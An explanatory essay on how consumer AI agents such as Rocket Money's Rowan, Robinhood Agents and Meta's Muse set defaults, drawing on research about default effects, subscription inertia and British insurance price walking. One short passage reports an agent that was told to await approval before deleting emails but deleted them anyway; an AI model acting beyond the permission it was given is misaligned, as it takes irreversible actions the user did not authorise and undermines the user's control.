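# Whose interests consumer AI agents serve when they act on defaults

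## What consumer AI agents do, and where defaults enter

A consumer AI agent is an AI system that acts for a person in a market. It can cancel subscriptions, switch a household to another supplier, buy goods or invest savings, whereas an adviser would only recommend these actions. The user is the person the agent acts for. The provider is the company that develops the agent or offers it to users. Two companies often share this work. For example, a budgeting firm may offer an agent that runs on an AI laboratory's model. According to PYMNTS's *Consumer AI Agents Put the Subscription Economy on Notice* (2026), several large American firms launched such agents in 2026, and users now give them access to inboxes, browsers and payment accounts. *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (Busch, 2026) cites rough estimates that agents could handle 10% to 20% of online retail transactions by 2030.

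Users don't specify every case in advance, so defaults determine some outcomes. A default is what happens if the person makes no choice, as when an insurance policy renews automatically. When an agent handles the contract for the customer, defaults can be set in more places, and the user has a harder time seeing who set them.

### Advising and acting

Chatbots and agents both run on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief by Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), distinguishes chatbots, which return an answer and wait for the next message, from agents, which go on to carry out a task in several steps. An agent chooses the steps toward the user's goal, calls outside tools such as a booking site or a payment service, and keeps information from one session to the next.

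Subscriptions show the difference between advising and acting. Caswell (2026), in *I used ChatGPT to audit my subscriptions*, used a chatbot to find nearly $2,000 a year in recurring charges. Such a list is advice, because someone still has to cancel the subscriptions. A chatbot can have access to bank data and still only give advice. Owens and Law (2026), in *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, mention a partnership between OpenAI and the financial technology firm Plaid that gives ChatGPT users guidance based on their income, debts and spending. In Britain, apps with permission to read a customer's account can identify regular payments, and some can also make payments, according to Which?'s *How your banking app can help you find unwanted subscriptions*.

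Before the user types anything, the provider has usually given the model instructions, called the system prompt, which users seldom see. A provider can use it to set the agent's tone, how the agent ranks offers, and when it must ask permission. Other rules are written in ordinary program code. In DBusiness' *Rocket Money in Detroit Debuts AI Agent Rowan to Monitor Client Finances*, an engineering executive at the budgeting company Rocket Money describes combining adaptable agents, for tasks that need flexibility, with "strict code where you need certainty".

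The distinction matters in practice because a model can fail to follow an instruction given in words. Genasci Smith and colleagues relay the case of a security researcher at Meta who told her agent, built on the open-source program OpenClaw, to suggest emails for deletion and wait for her approval. She reported that it deleted them anyway. One anecdote can't show how often this happens, but it does show that telling an agent to ask first may not stop it from acting without approval.

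### What was on sale by late 2026

Rocket Money (2026) launched Rowan, an agent that handles subscription renewals, on August 25. Rocket Money offers the agent and Anthropic, an AI laboratory, supplies the underlying technology, so the provider and developer differ. Selected subscribers got access first, with a wider release due later in the year. *What is Rowan by Rocket Money* (Devereux, 2026) explains that Rowan monitors the user's finances and detects free trials through a link to the user's email. Shortly before a trial becomes a paid subscription, Rowan texts the user to ask whether they want to keep the service. If the user replies "cancel", Rowan contacts the seller, cancels and confirms. It can also detect that someone is paying twice for the same streaming service, or that an internet bill has risen by $15, and offer to deal with it. Rowan costs $15 a month.

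So Rowan starts the conversation unasked but, on this account, cancels only after the user replies. It acts more freely once the user has given it a rule. In Devereux's example, the user tells Rowan to round up every coffee purchase to the next dollar and move the change into savings. Rowan then makes a transfer after each coffee purchase without asking again.

AI agents have made less progress with switching. MoneySuperMarket, a British price comparison service, added energy tariffs to its app inside ChatGPT in 2026. FinTech Global's *MoneySuperMarket adds energy comparison to ChatGPT app* reports that people can now compare deals during a conversation about their finances. The customer still chooses the deal, so the app advises rather than acts. Busch gives changing energy supplier as an example of what agents may do for consumers, but no AI agent that does this unasked seems to have reached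 the market by late 2026.

Older automatic services, which did not depend on the current kind of AI, went further. The British service Switchcraft described its terms in *We've helped people save millions on their bills*. It monitored the customer's energy plan, and when it found a better deal, it started a switch and sent an email. Unless the customer replied "no" or cancelled within five working days of the start, the switch went ahead, even if they never opened the email.

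The clearest case in investing is Robinhood Agents, which the American online broker Robinhood (2026) announced on September 29. The agents analyse the market, build strategies and trade from inside Robinhood's app. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported that all of the firm's roughly 29 million customers would get access, but Robinhood says access is limited to eligible customers in the United States. The user picks a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and gives it instructions in plain English, such as to buy $200 of Ford stock or run a whole strategy. The agent can spend only what the user has put into a separate account.

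By default, the user approves each trade before it goes through. The setup screens show this setting, and the user can turn it off at any time, after which the agent trades by itself. Robinhood also announced "Loops", which repeat a strategy around the clock until the user stops them, but Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* still listed them as coming soon at the end of October.

An earlier version, from May, lets technically minded customers connect an outside agent, and more than 150,000 had opened accounts to do so by late September. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* warns them that an agent told to skip approval can trade without confirmation. Roberts writes that agents are "transacting" nearly 30 million times a day on the platform, but Robinhood wrote that agents use its tools that often. Looking up a balance also uses a tool, so the figure is a poor measure of how much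 agents trade.

Some agents handle many kinds of tasks. Meta's Muse, released on September 8, sends emails, fills in forms and pays at checkout. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes it as more proactive and long-running than typical chatbots. It keeps working after the user closes the app, but asks for approval before it sends an email or buys something, according to Relevant Audience's *Meta launches Muse, an AI agent that books, fills forms and buys*. It pays through Stripe's Link wallet, which supplies either the user's saved payment method or a single-use card limited to the approved purchase. Techlicious names Gemini Spark and ChatGPT's agent mode as competitors.

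Robinhood also offers a credit card for agents, with a spending limit that only the user controls. Axios' *Robinhood launches AI stock trading and credit card* (2026) reported the company's promise that an agent with this card would look for the best prices and buy automatically on the user's instructions. KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* tested an Amazon tool that watches a product and buys it once the price falls far enough.

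Most of these descriptions come from the companies that sell the products, so they are good evidence of what the settings are meant to do but weak evidence of how the agents behave in use.

Genasci Smith and colleagues place agents on a spectrum, from those that pause before each action to those that complete a whole job unsupervised, and stress that somebody chooses where an agent sits on it. That seems right, but whether an agent asks is too coarse a test, because agents that ask can treat silence differently. Rowan, Robinhood's agent and Switchcraft's service all gave the user a chance to object. Rowan apparently lets a trial turn into a paid subscription if the user doesn't answer its text. Robinhood's agent, with approvals on, doesn't trade if the user doesn't answer. Switchcraft took no answer as consent to move.

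### Four places where a default can sit

An outcome the user never chose can come from the market's default, the agent's factory setting, the user's standing instruction, or the agent's guess when its instructions don't cover the case. One subscription can illustrate all four. Suppose a woman signs up for Meta One, Meta's paid plan, uses it for a month and then loses interest.

Without an agent, she keeps paying. Meta states in its terms that the plan renews every billing period unless she cancels, and adds that signing out or deleting an app does not end the subscription. Meta set this default for every subscriber. Forgetfulness is one reason people leave such renewals alone, though there are others. The market's default could be different. PYMNTS reports that new payment systems let agents buy a single use of a service, often for a few cents, which leaves nothing to renew.

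If she used an imaginary agent that works much as Rowan does, its provider would have had to set several values before she opened it: how many days before a renewal it messages her, how small a charge it ignores, and what it does if she doesn't answer. These are factory settings, values the provider sets and the user might never change. If the agent takes no answer to mean "leave it", Meta's renewal stands and she pays again; if it takes no answer to mean "cancel", the plan ends. In both cases, the provider has decided what happens when she does nothing.

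Real providers set different defaults for the same choice. When Robinhood (2026) launched its card for agents in May, customers had to opt in if they wanted to approve every purchase. For the September trading agents, approval was on by default. A customer who used both and never changed a setting would approve each trade but none of the card purchases. There may be good reasons for the difference, since a mistaken trade can cost more than a mistaken purchase, but the customer did not weigh them. Switchcraft also chose its customers' default rules, including the price threshold. It normally moved people on variable tariffs once a year, and might do so every six months if their supplier raised prices by more than 10%.

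Next, suppose the woman has told her agent to cancel anything she has not opened for two months. This is a standing instruction, which she gives once and the agent applies repeatedly. If the agent cancels Meta One without messaging her, it is fair to say she decided. But she decided about a class of cases, perhaps in March with a film service in mind, and the agent applies her instruction to something else in November.

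Standing instructions also vary widely in how much they settle. One of the sample orders Robinhood offers its customers is to hold 20% of the portfolio in one named share and 80% in another, which leaves the agent little room. Another is to build a portfolio of little-known companies across the AI supply chain, which leaves nearly everything open, including which companies to buy, how many, and how much money to put in each.

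In the remaining case, the agent has to guess. Suppose the woman has told her agent only to keep her bills down, and its provider lets it cancel things without asking. Nothing in her instructions covers Meta One, so the agent has to infer what she would want from the fact that she opened the app twice in August and once mentioned that she liked it for planning birthdays. Some products already act on this little evidence. Relevant Audience notes that Muse can act on details a person mentioned only once, and Genasci Smith and colleagues describe agents that check prices against a user's "learned preferences and willingness to pay" before they buy.

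It is harder to say who decided this time. She supplied the traces, the developer trained the model that interpreted them, and the provider wrote the system prompt and let the agent act. Nobody considered whether she should keep this subscription. If the guess is wrong, she may also have to pay for it. KSL reports that several large banks warn that a charge may stay with a customer who authorised an agent that then misunderstood.

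The four do not carry equal weight. A clear standing instruction removes the need to guess, but it overrides a factory setting only if the provider has made that setting adjustable. Whenever the agent does nothing, the market's default takes effect. The provider's settings also determine when the agent guesses and when it stops to ask, so they have more influence than a list of them would suggest.

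Robinhood's approval setting is a borderline case because customers see it during setup. A customer who reads it and leaves it on has arguably made a choice, but an observer can't distinguish that customer from one who tapped past it without choosing.

To tell who gains from a setting, we have to compare how the user and the provider fare under it with how they would have fared under another setting the provider could have picked. If the woman's agent leaves Meta One running, Meta collects another payment. Whether the agent's provider also benefits depends on who pays it and for what. If she had given the job to Muse, the agent's provider and the seller of the subscription would be the same company. For any such agent, we can ask who made each choice that the user's instructions left open, and who gains from it.

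## Why people stay with defaults

A woman who lets an unused subscription renew may have forgotten it, mean to cancel next week, or like having it. Her bank statement looks the same in each case, but an agent that handles the subscription for her should treat these cases differently. Most of what economists know about telling them apart comes from studies of retirement saving and health insurance among people who had no agent.

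The default effect is how much more often people take an option only because it is the default. To measure it, researchers compare similar people who have the same options but different defaults. *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes an American employer that automatically enrolled new staff in a 401(k), a workplace retirement account funded from salary. The default was to save 3% of pay at first, and later 6%. After 15 to 24 months, 24% of staff under the 3% default were saving 6%, compared with 49% under the 6% default, so the default effect on that option was about 25 percentage points.

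Inertia means staying with an arrangement when a better one is available, whatever the cause. A default effect doesn't prove inertia, because some people who stay may have no better option.

### Effort, inattention, advice and delay

The simplest reason people stay with defaults is that changing them takes effort, including forms, phone calls and often hard thinking about what to choose instead. Staying is sensible if switching takes more effort than the change is worth. Inattentive people don't weigh the two because changing the default doesn't occur to them. People may also read the default as advice, assuming that whoever set it knew what was good for them. Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018), in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, call this an endorsement effect. Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2011), in *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, instead list anchoring,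 a pull toward whatever number a person sees first.

Procrastination is harder to explain, because the person knows she would gain from acting and still doesn't act. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in *Choice and Procrastination*, model someone who can do a job once. She bears a cost c when she does it and gets a benefit g in every later period. She is present-biased, meaning that she counts present costs and benefits in full but multiplies all future ones by β, a number below 1.

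Leave out ordinary discounting and compare doing the job now with doing it next month. Waiting turns a cost of c today into a future cost that she counts as only βc, so it saves her c(1−β). It also loses her one month's benefit, which she counts as βg. She therefore waits when

c(1−β) > βg.

Suppose that switching broadband supplier would save a customer £10 a month but takes effort she values at £50. Suppose also that her β is 0.7, meaning she gives future effort and savings 70% of the weight she gives present ones. Putting off the effort for a month is worth £15 to her (0.3 × 50), and she values the saving she loses at only £7 (0.7 × 10), so she waits. The calculation is the same next month, and she waits again. After a year she has given up £120 to avoid a £50 job. Someone with a β of 1 would gain nothing by putting off the effort and would switch today.

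The inequality explains a delay of one month, but for the delay to be endless, she must also misjudge her own future behaviour. By the same arithmetic, she would accept a delay of two months, which she counts as a £14 loss, but not three months, which she counts as £21. If she correctly foresaw her own behaviour, she would switch within the first three months. But if she believes that her β will be 0.8 from next month on, she expects to be stricter with herself and to finish the job within two months. She accepts that delay, so she puts the job off, and she reasons the same way every month. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that any amount of such over-optimism is enough to produce endless delay for some task. They don't take "endless" literally, since deadlines and experience end many real delays.

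They also show that adding a better option can leave people worse off. Someone who would have taken the first cheaper tariff she saw might decide to compare the whole market instead, and then never do it.

Blumenstock and colleagues ran a field experiment to separate the reasons people stay with defaults. Roshan, Afghanistan's largest mobile phone operator, offered 949 of its employees a savings account. A lottery set each employee's starting contribution at 0% or 5% of salary, and the company's match at 0%, 25% or 50% of what the employee saved. Two months after the launch, employees who started at 5% were 40 percentage points more likely to be saving than those who started at 0%. The default raised participation about as much as the 50% match did.

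These employees knew that a lottery had set their rate, so they had little reason to read it as advice. They could change it with a call, an email or a text message. Inattention seems to have mattered little after the first month, because 6 of 224 employees changed their rate when the researchers texted reminders of the current rate and the number to call. A financial consultation that helped people work out what they would save at different rates led 54 of 469 to change. Employees who showed present bias in the researchers' measurements were also more likely to stay at their default.

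The authors attribute most of the effect to present bias combined with the mental effort of choosing a rate. That fits their results, although nearly nine in ten people kept the same rate after the consultation, including some who had already chosen their own. Because the lottery removed any hint of advice, the experiment can't show how much advice matters when an employer or provider chooses a default deliberately.

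Some evidence also casts doubt on the standard model of present bias. Bhargava and Conell Price (2019), in *Serenity Now*, found that some employees wrongly believed they were already enrolled in their 401(k), and enrolled at high rates once prompted to check. Employees would save more for a $10 gift card, but not after a clearer explanation of the much larger sum their employer would add later. In the paper's calculations, the standard model couldn't reproduce this pattern, even though it looks like present bias. The paper suggests that anxiety may explain it.

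### Automatic enrolment in retirement saving

The best-known study of a default effect is Madrian and Shea (2001), which examined a large American company that began to enrol new staff in its 401(k) unless they opted out. Among staff who had been there for 3 to 15 months, participation rose from 37% to 86%, according to Beshears and colleagues. Nearly two-thirds of the automatically enrolled workers had changed neither their saving rate nor their investments. Such research helped lead to a 2006 American law that encouraged automatic enrolment, and a 2022 law required it in most new plans.

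It is easier to enrol people in a savings plan than to make them richer. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) studies a natural experiment at each of nine firms that had introduced automatic enrolment, automatic escalation (a yearly rise in the saving rate unless the employee refuses) or both. Only staff hired after a certain date got the new default, so the paper compares 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before.

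In the long run, automatic enrolment raised saving by 0.6% of income, and escalation raised it by 0.2%. An earlier version of the paper put the effect of escalation at 0.3%, the figure in NBER's *Nudges and Retirement Saving* (2024). The effects of both policies are far below what older methods would suggest. Projecting from the first year of employment and assuming that 85% of staff accept escalation, as earlier research had found, would have raised the average estimate across the nine firms from 0.6% to 2.6%.

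For the four firms that introduced automatic enrolment alone, Beshears and colleagues calculate a gain of 2.2 percentage points when they project from the first year. With five years of data, the gain falls to 1.8 points, because people who had to sign up for themselves gradually caught up. It falls to 1.5 points after subtracting the employer contributions that staff forfeit when they leave too early, and to 0.6 after also subtracting withdrawals at job changes.

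Job changes cause much of the lost savings. In plans with automatic features run by the fund company Vanguard, 52% of new employees leave their jobs within three years. Someone who leaves before the first yearly increase in contributions never gets one, and someone who moves to another firm with automatic increases starts again at the lowest rate. Choi and colleagues found that leavers cashed out 42% of their balances on average. Employers could pay out accounts of less than $1,000 without the employee's consent, and automatic enrolment creates many small accounts.

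Opting out matters most for escalation. Across 21 plans, only 43% of employees accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. Many of those who accepted would probably have raised their saving anyway. But I put less weight on the escalation figure than on the enrolment figure because only two of the nine firms introduced escalation by itself. Assuming acceptance rates of about 60%, as in Vanguard's plans, raised the estimate from 0.2% to 0.9%.

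Some of the extra saving also comes from borrowing. In Britain, small employers had to start automatic enrolment on randomly assigned dates, which let Beshears and colleagues isolate its effect. Each month of enrolment added £32 to £38 to an employee's pension and £7 to unsecured debt.

These results carry over to consumer agents only in part. A workplace default ends when the employee leaves, but an agent could apply the same saving rule from job to job, so its effect might fade less. Borrowing is a problem for agents too. An agent may move the change from every coffee into savings while the user's credit card balance grows, and a count of successful transfers would not show the growing debt.

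### A default that people could feel at the pharmacy

A worker who saves too little may not notice for decades, but a bad default for drug insurance can hurt people straight away. In *The Behavioral Foundations of Default Effects*, Brot-Goldberg, Layton and colleagues (2023) studied defaults in Medicare Part D, an American programme that subsidises private prescription drug insurance, mostly for older people. The poorest members can join certain plans free and pay only a few dollars for a covered drug, so for them the plans differ mainly in which drugs they cover. When one of them turns 65, the programme picks one of the free plans at random and enrols her unless she chooses another.

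Nobody matched these plans to the people who got them. Even so, 84% of new members started in the plan they were assigned, and after five years 55% had never made their own choice.

The authors then looked at members whom the programme had placed in a plan earlier. Each year, insurers bid a price, and the programme calculates a subsidy from the average bid. By default, these members stay in their plan if its price is below the subsidy and move to another, randomly chosen free plan if it is above. Insurers can't predict the subsidy exactly, so members whose plans are priced just below it should be similar to those whose plans are priced just above it. Fewer than 1% of those below the subsidy changed plan, compared with about 97% of those above it.

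A member above the line could have kept her old plan by asking and paying a few dollars a month. That price explains part of the gap, since switching also rose by about 20 percentage points at the line among people who had originally chosen their own plan and whose default was always to stay. By the paper's estimate, price accounts for at most a quarter of the effect.

The new default reduced drug spending by the affected members by 6.4%, or about $213 on a base of $3,329. Some of them presumably switched to cheaper drugs that worked as well. If all drugs of the same class were perfect substitutes, the loss would be only 2.1%.

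If effort keeps people in their default plans, those with more to lose should be more likely to choose for themselves. Members who were placed in one of the worst-fitting plans cut their drug consumption by 12.6%, compared with 4.3% for members with better-fitting plans. Yet members with the worst fit were only 2.3 percentage points more likely to choose for themselves than members with the best fit. Effort alone could explain this only if 92% of members faced a hurdle worth more than $1,040 and 3% faced none, which Brot-Goldberg and colleagues find implausible.

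They also looked at people whose plans left the market and who were randomly assigned a new default each time. About 26% chose for themselves on some occasions and not on others. In their model, two-thirds of the variation in attention comes from temporary changes within a person and one-third from lasting differences between people. That fits inattention better than the idea that choosing takes each person a fixed amount of effort.

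These were older people on low incomes who faced long lists of covered drugs, so we shouldn't expect the same numbers for phone contracts. In *Opt-in or Opt-out?*, Bucher-Koenen, Wallossek and Winter found that automatically enrolling low-paid employees in Germany's public pension raised participation by 23 percentage points, but most of them still opted out. The effect was stronger among employees who didn't know whether they were enrolled. The researchers conclude that defaults are weaker when people have little to gain, the options are simple and leaving is easy.

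### Does someone who never opted out want the default?

Savers may be more active, and more rational, than their reputation suggests. Choi and colleagues found that at the firms with only automatic enrolment, about half of those still employed after five years had changed their saving rate at least twice since their first months. Earlier studies had concluded that savers behave as if changing a default cost them thousands of dollars, but *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2025) can fit the data with a cost of about $250. Choukhmane explains that his figure is lower because a worker who saves nothing now can save more later, so she loses less by waiting.

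What we can infer from a person staying with a default depends on why she stays. If only the effort of switching holds her back, the benefit of her best alternative doesn't outweigh that effort. If she procrastinates, we can infer a limit on her monthly loss but not on her total loss. The woman with the £50 job and a β of 0.7 would switch at once if it saved her more than about £21 a month, but she could lose £20 a month for years. If she never thought about switching, we can't infer anything about what she wants.

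The experiment in Afghanistan gives the most direct evidence against reading silence as consent. Of the 161 employees who started at 0% and had no top-up, one opted in during the first two pay periods. After six months, the researchers asked all employees whether they wanted to save from then on, with no top-ups for anyone. About 34% of respondents from that group chose to save. Some may have changed their minds by then, but it is unlikely that almost none of them had wanted to save at the start.

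The default also seems to have changed what people wanted. About half of the employees who had started at 5%, also without a top-up, chose to continue. Blumenstock and colleagues found that people defaulted into saving were less likely to say they were too short of money to save. A person can therefore come to want a default she never chose, so her later satisfaction may not show that the default was right.

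Staying with a default can also be a mistake. In *Automatic Enrollment with a 12% Default Contribution Rate*, Beshears, Guo and colleagues (2025) studied an employer that added money only to contributions above 12%, which made the default of exactly 12% a poor choice for most people. Employees who stayed at the default had incomes about a third lower than would otherwise be expected at that saving rate. The researchers suggest that poorer employees may find it psychologically harder to make an active decision.

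Never opting out is weak evidence that someone wants the default, and their answer to a direct question is much better evidence. But asking everyone about everything has drawbacks, and economists disagree about when it is worth it. In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009) studied a firm that made new employees choose whether to join its 401(k). This raised early enrolment by 28 percentage points compared with leaving them to sign up. They conclude that requiring a choice is best when people tend to procrastinate and want very different things, and that a default is better when people understand little about finance.

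The best default is also unclear. Bernheim and colleagues found that virtually any saving rate can be the best default, depending on why people stay with it and how one measures their welfare. They still see fairly robust grounds for two very different rates, zero and the highest rate that the employer matches.

Why people stay also affects whether improving a default has a drawback. If people respond to what is at stake, a better default leads some of them to stop choosing for themselves. If they hardly respond, as in Medicare, a better default helps those who stay and discourages almost nobody from choosing. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues therefore favour steering people toward the option that suits them best. This works better if the default can differ from person to person. Goda and Manchester, in *Incorporating Employee Heterogeneity into Default Rules for Retirement Plan Selection*, studied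 an employer that set the default pension plan by age, and calculated that varying defaults could bring considerable gains. An agent that knows a user's bills and habits could tailor a default far more closely than a rule based on age.

### What an agent removes and what it moves

An agent can remove most of the effort. If it reduces the £50 job to a £5 one, waiting saves the woman £1.50 and loses her £7, so she acts at once. It can also do the mental work that the consultation did in Afghanistan, and it can check every renewal date even if the user forgets. If inattention is as important as the Medicare evidence suggests, these checks could be worth more than the saved effort.

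Some of the old causes still affect how people set up and respond to an agent, however. Connecting accounts and reading through settings takes effort now and brings benefits later, so present-biased people put it off. A user who accepts the factory settings and plans to adjust them at the weekend is in much the same position as the employee who stayed at 3%. Inattention matters again whenever the agent asks a question and the user doesn't answer.

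People may be even more likely to treat a default as advice when it comes from an AI agent. The Afghan employees knew that a lottery had set their saving rate, but someone who hires an agent does so partly for its judgement and has good reason to assume that its settings are recommendations. None of these studies measured how strong that assumption is for AI agents. Trusting the settings would serve the user well if the provider chose them with her in mind, but would keep her in a worse arrangement if the provider chose them to make money. She might also find out later than the Medicare patient, who learns at the pharmacy that her plan doesn't cover her drug.

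## How firms profit from customers who do not act

Much of the money people lose through inertia goes to the companies they buy from. A seller that expects its customers to stay can keep billing them for something they no longer value. It can also attract them with a low price and raise it once they have stopped comparing offers.

Forgotten payments add up quickly. Suppose a man no longer wants a $15 subscription, and each month he has a 0.1 chance of noticing it in time to stop the next charge. He makes a first unwanted payment with probability 0.9, a second with probability 0.9 × 0.9, and so on. The expected number of unwanted payments is the sum of these probabilities, which is 0.9/0.1 = 9, for a total of $135. If his chance of noticing were 0.5, he could expect to make only one.

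### Subscriptions that outlast their value

A company's billing records show which customers renewed, but not which of them wanted to. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, addressed this by studying what happens when a bank replaces a customer's payment card. The customer usually has to give the seller her new card details, so if she does nothing, the subscription ends instead of renewing as it normally would. Cards mostly expire or go missing for reasons unrelated to any one subscription, so the replacement is a natural experiment.

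The economists used data from a large American card network to follow about 635,000 subscriptions from 2017 to 2021. The subscriptions were to ten big, unnamed services in fields such as entertainment, home security and newspapers. The services lost about 2% of their original subscribers in an ordinary month, but about 8% a month in the two months around a card replacement. One service lost more than 30% of its subscribers at that point.

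Some of these people may have moved the payment to another card. But spending on groceries and petrol soon returned to normal on the new cards, which suggests that most people were still using them. Others may have lost a service they liked because they forgot to update their details. About a fifth of all accounts that stopped paying for two months or more started paying again later in the study.

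The card data can't separate inattention from the effort of cancelling, so Einav and colleagues built one model of each. In both, v is the customer's net benefit, meaning what the service is worth to her in a month minus its price. It changes over time:

v(t) = ρ·v(t−1) + ε(t)

Here ρ measures how strongly last month's benefit carries over, and ε is a random change. Without inertia, she would cancel as soon as v turned negative.

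In the inattention model, the subscriber always thinks about the subscription after a card replacement, but in any other month she does so only with probability λ. In the switching-cost model, she thinks about it every month, but cancelling takes effort that she values at κ, so she stays until v falls below −κ. After a card replacement, renewing takes that effort instead, so she stays only if v is above κ.

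The estimates of λ average 0.18 and range from about 0.05 to 0.5. With a λ of 0.18, the man with the $15 subscription would make between four and five unwanted payments. With the lowest estimate, 0.045, he would make about 21 and lose more than $300.

Einav and colleagues then simulated ten years of renewals with and without inertia, and found that inertia roughly doubled sellers' revenue on average under either model. The average increase was 87% in the inattention model, with a range from 14% to 230%, and 120% in the switching-cost model. In the inattention model, customers of the service with the largest increase stayed for 14.2 months on average, but would have stayed for only 3.9 if they had always paid attention.

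The researchers suspect that inattention matters more than switching costs, though they call the evidence circumstantial. One reason to agree is that some of the estimated switching costs are implausibly large. For three services, the burden of cancelling would have to equal at least three times the average new subscriber's monthly net benefit.

The simulations treat customers who cancel as lost forever, which probably overstates the value of inertia. They also assume that every card replacement makes the customer choose whether to stay, although some sellers may receive the new card details automatically. Relaxing this second assumption increased the estimated effect of inertia.

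Sellers' extra revenue can be much larger than the harm to customers. In his *Discussion* of the paper, the economist Avner Strulov-Shlain agrees that much of the sellers' income comes from people who would rather not be customers, but finds it unclear how bad that is. A subscriber who values a $15 service at $14 loses a dollar a month by staying, while the seller collects the full price. The losses may also fall on people who can least afford them. Einav and colleagues looked separately at the 1.4% of consumers who had used a card for a cash advance, an expensive way to borrow. These consumers paid less attention to their subscriptions, and the ratio of revenue with inertia to revenue without it was 75% larger for them.

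One remedy simulated in the paper is a rule that ends a subscription every six months unless the customer actively renews it. The rule removed 45% of the extra revenue in the inattention model and 48% in the other. Ending subscriptions every month would remove all of it, but people who like a service would have to keep renewing it. For digital services, the paper suggests asking only customers whose accounts have been dormant for some time to renew.

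A consumer agent could apply that last rule without a change in the law if it can see whether the user opens the service as well as whether she pays for it. But many companies that help people cancel subscriptions sell that help by subscription. If the monthly fee for Rowan renews automatically, Rocket Money also gains from users who forget they have it.

### Customers who expect to forget

Einav and colleagues treated the set of subscribers as fixed, but automatic renewal can also affect who signs up. If customers know they are likely to forget to cancel, some will refuse the offer, and the seller will lose their business.

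Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026), in *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, tested this with more than a million readers of a European newspaper. Readers who reached the paywall received a cheap or free trial, which for some became a paid subscription unless they cancelled and for others ended automatically. Readers in the second group could subscribe the next time they hit the paywall, according to the experiment's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economic experiments.

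Automatic renewal helped the newspaper at first because many people who accepted it stayed subscribed through inertia. But it cut take-up by 35% and, over 20 months, reduced the total number of subscribers by 23%. Miller and colleagues conclude that most consumers foresee their own inertia and allow for it.

This is good evidence that inertia is less profitable than it looks from the renewals alone, though how much less depends on the service. If automatic renewal drives away 35% of customers, the seller needs about 54% more revenue from each remaining customer to break even (1/0.65 ≈ 1.54). In the inattention model of Einav and colleagues, the increase exceeds 54% for six of the ten services. The comparison is rough, since it applies one newspaper's figure to very different businesses and ignores differences between the people who leave and those who stay. But it suggests that customers'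 foresight can make automatic renewal a mistake for some sellers while leaving it very profitable for others.

Customers who foresee their own inertia can also lose out. Some readers who turned down the renewing trial would presumably have enjoyed the newspaper for a month, but they stayed away because they expected to forget to cancel. An agent that cancelled reliably would let them accept the trial. People who don't foresee their inertia would gain more from such an agent, but they have less reason to look for one.

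### Low prices for newcomers, high prices for those who stay

Insurers can also profit from inertia by changing their prices. In Medicare Part D, the American drug insurance programme, insurers can set new premiums every year, and members rarely switch plans. Ericson (2014), in *Consumer Inertia and Firm Pricing in the Medicare Part D Prescription Drug Insurance Exchange*, explains that in theory, because insurers can't commit to future prices, they will raise prices for existing members and introduce cheaper plans to attract new ones.

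Ho, Hogan and Scott Morton (2017), in *The Impact of Consumer Inattention on Insurer Pricing*, estimated that the average plan member would save $1,050 over three years if all members paid attention. That figure comes from a model of how insurers would reprice their plans in response. One member who started paying attention alone wouldn't cause that repricing.

Some economists object that competition gives the profit back. If a loyal customer is worth a lot later, insurers will compete to sign her up now, and the entry price will fall. Coen, Gavazza and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating Inaction*, set out a model in which this happens. Two firms each sell to customers who buy twice. A fraction λ (here the share of passive customers, rather than the chance of paying attention) stays with the same firm without looking, and everyone else shops again. Passive customers pay the highest price the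 firm may charge, K. With demand split evenly, the price for new customers is

p = c − δλK/(2 − λ)

where c is the price if nobody were passive and δ is how much the firm values next year's money compared with this year's. All prices are measured above cost. The firm subtracts the expected profit from passive customers, λK, and spreads it over everyone who pays the entry price, including active customers who switch again in their second year.

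Suppose half of the customers are passive, c is £200, K is £600 and δ is 0.9. The discount is £180, so new customers pay £20 above cost. An active customer pays that price twice, £40 in total, while a passive one pays £20 and then £600, or £620 in total. If nobody were passive, everyone would pay £400.

In this example, competition returns more than the whole gain to customers, since the average customer pays £330 rather than £400. But the passive customer pays £220 more than she would in a market without inertia, while the active customer pays £360 less. The objection can therefore be right about the average customer even though passive customers lose. The example also implies that if consumer agents made everyone active, today's bargain hunters would lose their cheap deals. The Medicare estimate suggests that competition returned less in that market, because the average member would gain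 if everyone paid attention.

### Britain bans higher prices for renewing customers

British home and motor insurers raised prices for loyal customers. The law firm Linklaters, in *Measures to protect loyal home and motor insurance customers*, reports that 6 million of them would have saved £1.2 billion in 2018, or about £200 each, if they had paid the average price for their risk. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British insurers, reported in its *General insurance pricing practices market study* that many customers wrongly believed their renewal price was competitive, and that some insurers made automatic renewal harder to cancel.

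Since January 2022, the FCA has banned "price walking", the practice of charging customers more the longer they stay. An insurer may not charge a renewing customer more than it would charge an equivalent new customer for the same policy.

The regulator's economists published the official evaluation, *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies* (Chan, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025), using a sample of about 19.5 million policies from 2019 to early 2024. Existing home insurance customers paid £95.38 more on average than new ones before the ban and £49.17 more after it. Almost all of the narrowing came from new customers, whose average price rose by about £46, while existing customers paid 49p less. A nearly unchanged price was still a gain for existing customers, because inflation was high and insurers expected much larger claims.

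In motor insurance, new customers paid £20.76 more than existing ones before the ban and £109.19 more after it. The FCA counts the wider gap as a success because existing customers are less risky on average, so they had been overpaying for their risk even though their bills were slightly lower.

These comparisons can't show what the ban caused, because prices were rising for other reasons. Chan and colleagues also compared policies that had been subject to price walking with those that had not. They estimate that the ban cut motor prices by £6.63 per policy, little more than 1%, with a plausible range from 68p to £12.59. They found no significant effect on home prices. Over ten years, the central estimate for motor insurance implies savings of £1.6 billion, compared with the £2.5 billion the FCA had predicted.

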